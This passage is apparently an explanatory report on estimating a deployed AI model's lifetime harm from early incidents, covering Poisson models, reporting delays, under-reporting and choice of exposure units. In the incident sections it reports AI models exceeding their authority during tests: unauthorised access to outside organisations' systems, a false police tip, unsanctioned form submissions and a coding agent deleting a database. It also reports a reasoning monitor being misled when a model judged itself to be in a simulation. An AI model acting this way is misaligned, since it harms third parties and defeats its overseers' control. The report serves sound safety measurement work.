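# Projecting the Lifetime Harm of a Deployed AI Model from Early Incidents

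## What a lifetime harm projection is and what it needs

A lifetime harm projection is an estimate of the total harm an AI model will do between its release and its withdrawal. Analysts make it after people have used the model for a few weeks or months, when only a handful of harmful events have been recorded. The methods come mostly from reliability engineering, the study of how often machines fail, and from epidemiology, where case reports are incomplete and nobody knows exactly how many people were exposed. The harms are varied. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a financial scam worth $25.6 million, help with planning attacks with explosives, and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

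Suppose an assistant has had 100 million conversations since its release. Its developer has recorded eight incidents, none of them severe, which occurred after 3, 8, 15, 26, 38, 55, 72 and 95 million conversations. The developer expects the assistant to reach 2 billion conversations before retirement. Eight incidents in 100 million conversations is one per 12.5 million. At that rate, 2 billion conversations would produce 160 incidents, 152 of them still to come.

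### Who needs the number

Developers need a lifetime harm projection when they decide whether to leave a model in service. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk and keep monitoring the model after release. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, they restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. They therefore have to consider future harm as well as harm so far. A developer that decides before release has no incidents from public use to go on. OpenAI was in that position in September 2026 when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

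Regulators have to interpret the incident reports they receive. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that EU rules require developers to collect data after release but do not specify how to analyse it. They also interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals in early 2026, who consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe.

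For insurers, the projection is close to the price of coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing data on the frequency and size of losses as a gap that affects all pricing. An underwriter would want an observable signal from the AI system that tracks how often losses occur and maps to their expected size. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports seeing no public demonstration of a signal that does both.

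### The harm identity

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity of a violation when one happens. A lifetime projection extends that product over everything the model will do:

Expected lifetime harm = Σₜ Σₖ (Eₜₖ × rₜₖ × sₜₖ)

Here t runs over periods, such as months, and k over kinds of use. E is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. The incident rate r is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and s is the average severity of an incident, in dollars, injuries or another unit that suits the harm. Exposure times rate gives the expected number of incidents, and multiplying that by severity gives the expected harm. For the assistant, 1,900 million future conversations at 0.08 incidents per million give the 152 expected incidents. If the average incident cost $10,000,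 the expected future harm would be $1.52 million.

The projection sums over kinds of use because an average can hide where the harm arises. For example, a model might answer 90 million homework questions, with one incident per 100 million, and carry out 10 million tasks as an agent that operates other software by itself, with one incident per million. The questions would contribute 0.9 expected incidents and the agent tasks would contribute 10. Doubling the number of questions would raise the total by only about 8%, while doubling the number of agent tasks would nearly double it.

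Early incidents provide no evidence about exposure, which must be taken from usage logs for the past and a business forecast for the future. They are direct evidence about the rate, but only for the uses people have already tried and the period already observed. Applying that rate to next year requires a further assumption, and the incidents provide no rate for kinds of use that do not exist yet. They show how severe a typical incident is, but little else about severity. If one incident in ten were severe, a run of eight would include no severe ones 43% of the time, and about 15 of the 152 incidents to come would be severe. Where severity has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm, the early record may be missing the incidents that matter most.

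### Incidents, exposure and lifetime

An incident is a recorded event in which use of the model caused harm, under a stated definition. Wei and Heim found no consensus on that definition as of July 2025. The OECD's 2024 version, as quoted by the law and technology blog beSpacific, covers events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Wei and Heim also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful evidence, but counting them changes what the total means. If a projected total of 160 events includes near misses, fewer than 160 of those events would cause harm.

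The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one, as an example from Mengesha and colleagues shows. They examined how often US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, had two fully matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using published figures on user numbers and on how often OpenAI's models responded badly, the researchers estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Missing reports explain part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from a difference in definition, because the estimate includes every bad response, while such conversations seldom reach a news-based database unless physical harm followed. An analyst who multiplied the estimated number of incidents by the average severity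 in the database would therefore greatly overstate the harm.

Exposure needs a unit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, written for the analysis of nuclear plant data, describes exposure time as the length of time during which the events of interest can occur, in units such as reactor-critical-years. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest miles driven, hours spent on tasks, or tool calls (each use of outside software by a model). A count becomes a rate only when it is divided by exposure. In their data, Waymo's test cars in California had 224 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) between December 2017 and November 2019, and Zoox's had 58. Waymo had driven so much further that its rate was about seven times lower, at 0.083 per thousand miles against 0.593 for Zoox.

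The number of bad responses can also rise while their rate falls. In the self-harm case, the number of bad responses rose, but the estimated number of relevant conversations grew faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from about 60% to about a third. This fall assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

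The deployment lifetime is the total period or exposure over which a model is in use. For the assistant, it is 2 billion conversations. Measuring the lifetime in conversations rather than months keeps a surge of new users from looking like a rise in the incident rate, because the surge only uses up the lifetime faster. The lifetime also depends partly on the developer's decisions. If the developer withdraws the assistant because 152 further incidents seem too many, those incidents won't occur, so the projection has to mean the harm that would follow if the model stayed in service as planned.

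### The Poisson process

Some of the eight incidents are luck. With the same underlying danger the assistant might have had five by now, or twelve. The usual model of this luck is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a given rate. If the expected number of incidents over some stretch of exposure is μ, the probability of exactly n incidents is

P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

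At 0.08 incidents per million conversations, the expected number of incidents in 25 million conversations is μ = 2. The chance of seeing none is e^(−2), or 13.5%, so 25 million conversations without an incident are weak evidence that the developer has fixed anything.

In a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the rate changes over time or exposure, and the expected number of incidents is the area under the rate curve. The assistant had five incidents in its first 50 million conversations and three in its second 50 million. Those are the expected counts if the rate was 0.10 per million conversations in the first half and 0.06 in the second. If the rate then stayed at 0.06, the expected number of incidents in the remaining 1,900 million conversations would be 114, which is 38 fewer than simple scaling gives. The gaps between incidents also suggest a decline, since none is shorter than the one before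 it. But with a constant rate, at least five of eight incidents would fall in the first half 36% of the time, so the split alone doesn't show that the rate fell. Analysts often describe this kind of trend with a formula such as the Crow-AMSAA model, in which expected cumulative incidents follow a power law.

Pan and colleagues modelled each company's rate of Californian disengagements per mile as changing by a constant percentage each month. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's fell by an estimated 2% or so a month, but the researchers could not distinguish this from no change once they allowed for overdispersion (counts that vary more than they would in a Poisson process). Waymo's record had 224 events, compared with eight in the assistant's.

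### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range for an unknown quantity such as the true rate. At an earlier point, 20 million conversations after release, the assistant had had three incidents. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits of 0.62 and 8.77 for a count of three, so the expected number of incidents per 20 million conversations could plausibly have been anywhere between those limits. Over the full lifetime, which has a hundred times as many conversations, that is 62 to 877 expected incidents, with a central estimate of 300. The later estimate of 160 lies inside this range. As Idaho National Laboratory explains, the 95% describes the procedure, which produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of data sets. Any particular interval either contains it or does not.

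A prediction interval is a range for a future count. It has to allow for uncertainty about the rate and for random variation, which would remain even if the rate were known exactly. RDocumentation, an online manual for the statistical language R, illustrates this random variation with a Poisson distribution whose mean is known to be 2. The range from 0 to 4 covers 94.7% of outcomes, and 0 to 5 covers 98.3%.

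The manual also describes Nelson's 1970 method for the usual case in which the rate is unknown. Suppose the assistant has X incidents in one stretch of 20 million conversations and Y in the next. If the rate has not changed, each of the X + Y incidents was equally likely to fall in either stretch, so the split behaves like a series of coin tosses. The prediction interval includes every value of Y that would not make the split implausibly uneven. With X = 3, a Y of 11 is inside the 95% interval because a fair coin gives three heads or fewer in 14 tosses 2.9% of the time, just above the 2.5% allowed on each side. A Y of 12 is outside it, at 1.8%. Zero is also inside, so the 95% prediction interval is 0 to 11, somewhat wider than the confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8. The second stretch actually had two incidents, at 26 and 38 million conversations.

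A regulator asking how dangerous the assistant is needs the confidence interval, while an insurer who will pay for the incidents that actually happen needs the prediction interval. The difference between the two matters less over a long future. If the rate were known to be exactly 0.08 per million, chance alone would move the 152 by only about 25 either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the rate.

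### What simple scaling assumes

Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong, and the projection of 152 rests on several assumptions that the eight incidents cannot confirm. The first is that the developer knows of every incident so far. If only half were recorded, the number still to come is 304. Recent incidents are especially easy to miss. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases typically record AI incidents by the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event.

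Scaling also assumes that the rate stays constant for another 1,900 million conversations, nineteen times the exposure observed so far. Any error in this assumption multiplies the error in the count. If half the incidents were missed and the future rate is twice the past one, the projection rises from 152 to 608.

People may also start using the assistant for different things. The usage mix, meaning the shares of exposure that come from different kinds of use or user, can change even if the total number of conversations matches the forecast, and the overall incident rate changes with it.

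A lifetime harm projection also assumes that users are passive, so that harm accumulates with ordinary use as crashes accumulate with miles. Attackers violate this assumption because they look for failures and repeat whatever works. Mengesha and colleagues make the same assumption in their framework and report that it failed for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. They could not classify the trend in either, because attackers do not disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

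Finally, converting 152 incidents into an amount of harm assumes that future incidents will be about as serious as the eight mild ones on record.

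## Counting incidents when many are missed or reported late

The projection for the assistant is based on eight recorded incidents. Others may have happened that the developer hasn't heard about, and some of those will be reported later. An analyst therefore has to use the recorded incidents to estimate how many actually happened.

### From event to record

A harmful event becomes a recorded incident only if somebody notices it, traces it to the model, reports it and judges that it meets the definition. The success rates of these four steps multiply, so if each were 80%, the record would contain 41% of incidents, and if each were 60%, it would contain 13%.

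Even a model's developer can take months to notice an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and the police learned of it in early October. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, may never find out about an incident. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that businesses that deploy a model should also report incidents.

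Investigators need evidence to trace the harm to the model. For AI agents, which act through other software, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools as useful. A user whose files have disappeared may have none of these. Public reports come mainly from outside the companies that do have them. Wei and Heim observe that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

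The last step depends on the definition and on whoever applies it. US government guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that such an incident counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. Under a definition that requires harm, many of these events would be near misses. Classifiers may also disagree about the same report. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers, because the tracker relies on such models to classify incidents.

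### What one entry stands for

The AI Incident Database counts the death of a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 as one incident. It also counts the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one incident, with 12 reports attached, although Mills (2026) writes in the Axios article *Scoop* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part.

The OECD's incident monitor has a similar range. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records one mistake at one company. Another OECD record covers a legal settlement over the effects of Meta's platforms on teenagers' mental health, a harm that would have built up over very many sessions.

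Repeated runs of the same task cause a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for these tests, which also covers OpenAI's agents. An analyst who measures exposure in runs has to count incidents in runs too, which gives a rate of 21% (nine of 43) rather than 2% (one of 43).

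### A test against mandatory reports

Autonomous vehicle collisions in California are a rare case where a news-based record can be checked against a nearly complete one. Companies that test these vehicles there must report collisions to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports month by month with vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, from January 2019 to February 2025.

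The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction to allow for late news coverage. The correlation peaked at 0.199, with the news two months behind the collision reports, and was not statistically significant at any shift.

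They also used the level and recent trend of each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have given 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

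Part of this disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state had at least one collision in every month. The database also covers other states and includes events that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The paper also mistakenly gives 85 months for a period that spans 74. Even so, an analyst with only the news record would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

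Incident counts based on news reports sometimes moved in the opposite direction from actual incidents. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions fell to nearly zero. Over the next six months, the database count rose, though not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute the rise to heavy press coverage.

Reports were often late, too. The average delay for the database's 75 vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 was 170 days. The curve the researchers fitted to these delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. On that curve, about one incident in eight takes more than a year to be reported. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day.

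News reports are probably an even poorer guide to chatbot incidents than to vehicle collisions. Harmful conversations are private and users may not recognise the harm, whereas a collision leaves a damaged car on a public road and a few identifiable companies operate the vehicles. This is an inference from the vehicle data, because no comparable mandatory record of harmful conversations exists. Analysts can use news reports to learn what kinds of harm occur and treat well-documented cases as a minimum count, but a change in the number of reports is weak evidence of a change in the number of incidents.

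### Correcting for late reports

Reporting delay matters most for a young model, because all of its incidents are recent. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of m days. The chance that a report has arrived within a days of the incident is then 1 − e^(−a/m). Averaging this over incidents spread evenly across the first T days gives

Share reported by day T = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

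When m and T are both 90 days, the share is e^(−1), or about 37%. If the assistant's 100 million conversations took 90 days and reporting delays followed this pattern, eight known incidents would imply about 22 in total. The estimated rate would rise from 0.08 to about 0.22 per million conversations, and the projection of future incidents would rise from 152 to about 413.

The missing reports come mostly from the latest weeks, so a constant incident rate looks like a falling one. If a larger service had the same delays and 30 incidents in each of its first three months, its developer would know of about 17 incidents from the first month, 12 from the second and 4 from the third at the end of that period. A trend fitted to those counts would wrongly show incidents falling.

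Reporting delay could also explain the apparent decline in the assistant's record, from five incidents in the first 45 days to three in the second 45. By day 90, reports would have arrived for about 52% of incidents from the first period and 21% of those from the second. If incidents occurred at a constant rate, eight known incidents would therefore split into 5.7 and 2.3 on average, a steeper fall than the one observed.

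Nowcasting means estimating the current situation from incomplete data. The simplest method is to divide each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. For the assistant, the five reports from the first half become about 10 incidents and the three from the second half become about 14, so an apparent decline becomes an estimated rise. The rise is weak evidence, because one more report in the second half would add nearly five incidents to the estimate.

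The researchers who studied the vehicle data calculated each reporting delay by subtracting the incident date from the report date, and discarded delays that were negative or longer than five years. They then fitted a distribution to the remaining delays and used it to scale up the incident counts for the most recent six months, or four months for deepfakes. In their fitted distribution for vehicles, about 18% of delays exceed six months, so the older counts they left unadjusted would still be incomplete.

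Early data on a new model also provide little information about its reporting delays. After 90 days, no observed delay can be longer than 90 days. If the true average were 90 days, the delays observed so far would average only about 25 days. Using that figure, an analyst would estimate 11 incidents instead of 22. The analyst could instead borrow the delay distribution from an older model, or fit one that allows for delays too long to have been observed yet.

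Insurers face the same problem when accidents have happened but customers have not yet made their claims. Their chain-ladder method estimates growth directly from past records, without a formula for the delay. It groups incidents by the month in which they happened and follows how many are known at later dates. For the service with 30 incidents a month, the record might look like this:

| Month of incident | Known at end of that month | Known one month later | Known two months later |
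|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Second | 5 | 12 | |
| Third | 4 | | |

The counts of known incidents from the first two months each rose over the following month, from a combined 9 to 24, a factor of 2.67. The first month's count then rose from 12 to 17, a factor of 1.42. Multiplying the third month's four known incidents by both factors gives an estimated total of about 15 for that month, and multiplying the second month's 12 by the later factor gives 17.

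The resulting estimates of 17, 17 and 15 correctly suggest a steady rate, but they are far below 30 because the table contains no report that took longer than three months. Insurers add a "tail factor" for later claims, usually based on older business. For a new AI model, the tail factor would have to come from an earlier model, whose users and reporting channels may have differed.

### Incidents that nobody reports

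Some incidents are never reported, so waiting longer won't add them to the count. An analyst who knows the reporting fraction, the share of incidents that people eventually report, can correct for this by dividing the number of reports by it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At that fraction, 100 reports imply about 110 collisions.

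Drug safety is the field with the longest experience of much lower reporting rates. Regulators began collecting reports of side effects systematically in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors and patients still fail to report most side effects. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, or about 17 side effects for every report. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or from about 6 to 50 side effects per report. The median for specific serious reactions was 85%.

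Publicity also changes the fraction of incidents that get reported, since a safety warning can prompt doctors to report reactions they would previously have ignored. Drug regulators therefore avoid using the number of reports alone to estimate how often a reaction occurs. Instead, they often check whether the reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. The same comparison could show that an AI model has an unusually high share of data-deletion reports, for example, but not how many deletions occurred.

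Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the missing number from two overlapping lists. Suppose a survey of the assistant's users finds six incidents, and three of them are among the eight that the developer already knew. The developer's record contains half of the survey's incidents, which suggests that it contains half of all incidents:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 8 × 6 / 3 = 16

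Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The estimated total is 16 incidents, which would double the projection. The two lists contain 11 different incidents, so about five are on neither. Because the lists are so short, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. An overlap of two would give 24 incidents, and an overlap of four would give 12.

The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Serious incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. Harms that users never recognise may be missing from every list. The estimate also includes some incidents whose reports are merely late, so multiplying it by a delay correction would count those incidents twice.

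### How hard the developer looks

Counts also depend on how thoroughly a developer searches its own records. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which had happened during a model evaluation. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 transcripts from its own evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

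In August, Anthropic examined a set of transcripts that search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The count rose from zero to three to four in a few weeks, although all four incidents happened before the search began.

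Finding the same four incidents again is some evidence that the list of severe incidents is complete, but it would be stronger evidence if the searches had been independent in the capture-recapture sense. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was operating in a simulation. Other automated searches may well miss similar incidents for the same reason.

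A lower severity threshold produced more cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes events the company considered significantly less severe, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that these forms included 20 visa applications to the State Department.

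OpenAI's count also grew. On September 16, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the additional cases and a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Ten days later, *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that the company had notified dozens of outside parties and had not finished its review.

Mills gave a far larger figure that September, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total included both successful and failed attempts to bypass safeguards, and it covered tests designed to provoke misbehaviour as well as real use. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, so the total cannot be used as a count of harmful incidents. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate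 of misbehaviour can produce a total that large.

Differences between companies' incident counts may reflect what they publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Because these counts depend on what each company published, they don't show that Anthropic's models cause seven times as many incidents.

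A lifetime projection needs to count incidents in testing separately from those in public use. All four of Anthropic's severe incidents occurred in cybersecurity evaluations, without the safeguards that accompany its released models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the Hugging Face intrusion primarily to a research model that only OpenAI used. These incidents affected outsiders, but their rate should be calculated per test run, because dividing them by the number of public conversations would give a meaningless result.

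The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, happened while a business was using a coding agent for its own work. The AI Incident Database has similar entries about a startup founder who lost most of the files in a home directory and an engineer who lost a production database. Incidents like these belong in a projection for the released model involved.

### Who must report what

The main reporting rules differ in whom they cover and how quickly they require a report. As of December 2026 they are:

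| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
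| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House statement, October 2026 | All AI companies disclose incidents involving their models | Immediately | No stated penalty |

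The dates for Article 73 follow from an amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit decisions.

The White House called disclosure "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that its statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this. Later that month, federal agencies published voluntary guidance that covers incidents during training and evaluation and creates channels for sharing near misses. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

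The state laws and the EU articles set high thresholds. California's critical safety incidents, for example, include a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The assistant's eight mild incidents would probably fall below all the thresholds, so official records will be more useful for estimating the frequency of severe harm than for counting ordinary incidents. The number of reports can also jump when a new reporting duty takes effect, even if the models cause no more harm than before.

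## Choosing what to divide by: users, conversations, tasks or attempts

After correcting the incident count, an analyst divides it by exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with more users can accumulate more failures without being less reliable. Few AI incident records include exposure figures. Pan and colleagues use records that lack these figures only to classify the causes of failures, not to calculate rates.

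### Why miles work for vehicles

Road safety statistics use several denominators, even though a car can crash on any mile it drives and its odometer counts them all. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* (2025) gives US road injuries as 75 per 100 million miles, 729 per 100,000 people and 1,028 per 100,000 licensed drivers. The rate per mile is useful for comparing two kinds of vehicle, while a hospital planning for its area needs the rate per person.

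Mileage is not always available, even for vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the published crash counts are not adjusted for exposure. IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute, has urged NHTSA to require standard mileage reports.

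Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to estimate the miles. They derived about 57 million for 2024 from an industry association's totals. For 2025, they scaled up Waymo's published mileage based on its share of the industry and got about 187 million. Relevant incidents in the federal record nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

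Their figure for Waymo's share averaged its 49% share of the industry's miles and its 68% share of the industry's crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which is what the rate is supposed to measure. The conclusion still holds here, because either share alone would give a 2025 rate below the 2024 rate, about 4.4 with the 49% share and about 7.5 with the 68% share.

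The incidents and the exposure must also cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides 39 vehicle incidents from the news by 23.4 million test miles in California to get 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents came from several states, so dividing by California miles alone overstates the rate of news-reported incidents. The monthly rate drifted down while the raw count stayed flat, although the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

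Some miles are also harder to drive than others. Lin and colleagues cite a checklist for crash studies that includes matching location, road type and operating conditions before comparing rates.

### Candidates for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the mile. One conversation may be a question about spelling, and another may be an agent's night of work on a company's servers. The main candidates each make a different assumption about where harm comes from:

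| Unit of exposure | What a constant rate assumes | Who can measure it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Every user brings the same risk | Developers, who often publish it | People start using the model more |
| Conversations | A short question is as risky as a long session | Developers | Conversations grow longer or turn into agent tasks |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Risk grows with the amount of text | Developers and hosting companies | Models write more reasoning for each answer |
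| Tool calls | Every call is equally risky | Developers and businesses that run agents | Agents make many harmless calls |
| Agent-hours | Risk builds up with working time | Businesses that run agents | Agents get faster |
| Conversations on a risky subject | The harm arises only in these conversations | Developers, with an automated classifier | The classifier changes or makes many errors |
| Attempted attacks | Every attempt is equally likely to succeed | Nobody in full | Failed attempts go unseen |

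Developers publish user numbers more readily than other measures of use, but how much each person uses a model can change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more they use it and the more kinds of task they bring to it. Google's *Q4 earnings call* reports "significantly higher engagement per user" for its Gemini app. The same problem arises when counting the jurisdictions whose police use facial recognition. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions where police use it rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Over the same period, police searches with one commercial product doubled.

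Token counts can grow much faster than user numbers. Google (2025) reported over 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app in the third quarter of 2025, and 7 billion tokens a minute from customers who build its models into their own products. By Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), the app's users had grown by 46% to 950 million, and the token figure had tripled to about 22 billion a minute. The two figures describe different groups of customers, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

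For agents, tool calls and hours are closer to the work being done. An agent that reads 1,000 files and deletes one has made 1,001 calls, but only one could destroy data. An analyst studying data loss would do better to count only the calls that change or delete something. Hours can mislead when an agent's speed changes. If an agent becomes twice as fast but makes the same number of mistakes per task, its incident rate per hour doubles.

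Counting only conversations on a risky subject comes closest to counting the opportunities for harm, but a classifier has to find those conversations among many others. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 10,400 messages, of which only 450 would be genuine. Using the flagged messages as the denominator would make the rate of harmful responses look about twenty times lower than it is. If the developer later improved the classifier, the rate would appear to jump.

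Attempted attacks would be the natural unit for deliberate misuse, but attackers do not report their failures. For deepfake investment scams, Mengesha and colleagues could count only the people scammers might reach, about 249 million American adults who use the internet. That number has been stable since 2023, so dividing the number of victims by it does not change the trend.

Developers and operators hold most of the useful exposure data. Lin and colleagues note that these data holders may also have an interest in the result, and recommend that they disclose their definitions and methods so that outsiders can interpret it. Public incident collections can't supply the missing exposure data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, samples public disclosures rather than agent runs, so there is no known number of runs to divide its records by.

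### How the unit changes the projection

Suppose a service has the following record over two quarters:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incidents | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Users | 10 million | 12 million | +20% |
| Conversations | 200 million | 300 million | +50% |
| Tokens | 400 billion | 1,200 billion | +200% |
| Incidents per million users | 2.0 | 2.5 | +25% |
| Incidents per 100 million conversations | 10 | 10 | 0% |
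| Incidents per 100 billion tokens | 5.0 | 2.5 | −50% |

The service became more dangerous per user, less dangerous per token, and stayed the same per conversation. All three measures are correct, but which one matters depends on why the average conversation doubled in length. If the model now writes long passages of reasoning that users never see, the extra tokens add few opportunities for harm, and the fall per token is little evidence that the service is safer. If the model instead completes longer tasks, with more steps that could go wrong, the fall may reflect a real improvement.

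The choice matters more when projecting future incidents, because the projection assumes that the chosen rate will stay constant. Suppose the developer expects 15 million users, 450 million conversations and 3,600 billion tokens in a later quarter. The second quarter's rates would then give about 38 incidents based on users, 45 based on conversations and 90 based on tokens.

If the assistant's future conversations were twice as long and risk grew in proportion to length, the projection would double from 152 further incidents to 304.

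With a long record, an analyst could look for the unit whose incident rate stayed steadiest as usage changed. Eight incidents are too few for that, so the analyst has to reason from how the harm occurs. Data deletion might be counted per agent task, and bad medical advice per health conversation. A lifetime projection can use both units, as long as it multiplies each rate by exposure measured in the same unit. The developer must also be able to forecast how many of those units there will be, since a precise rate per risky conversation is little use if the developer can predict only the number of users.

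### The case of chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a "monitoring question" that defines both the incidents and the exposure. It has four parts. In the self-harm case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity for harm is a user's request for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a bad response from the chatbot, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

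The researchers then grade the evidence in four tiers. At tier 1, an authoritative source such as a crash registry provides the number directly. At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources. At tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the case falls into tier 4 and the analyst abstains. The final classification is only as reliable as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

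Both estimates in the self-harm case are tier 2. The researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% or so who are in the United States, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they assumed that the share of bad responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The weekly figures below follow from these inputs, with July's number of users interpolated:

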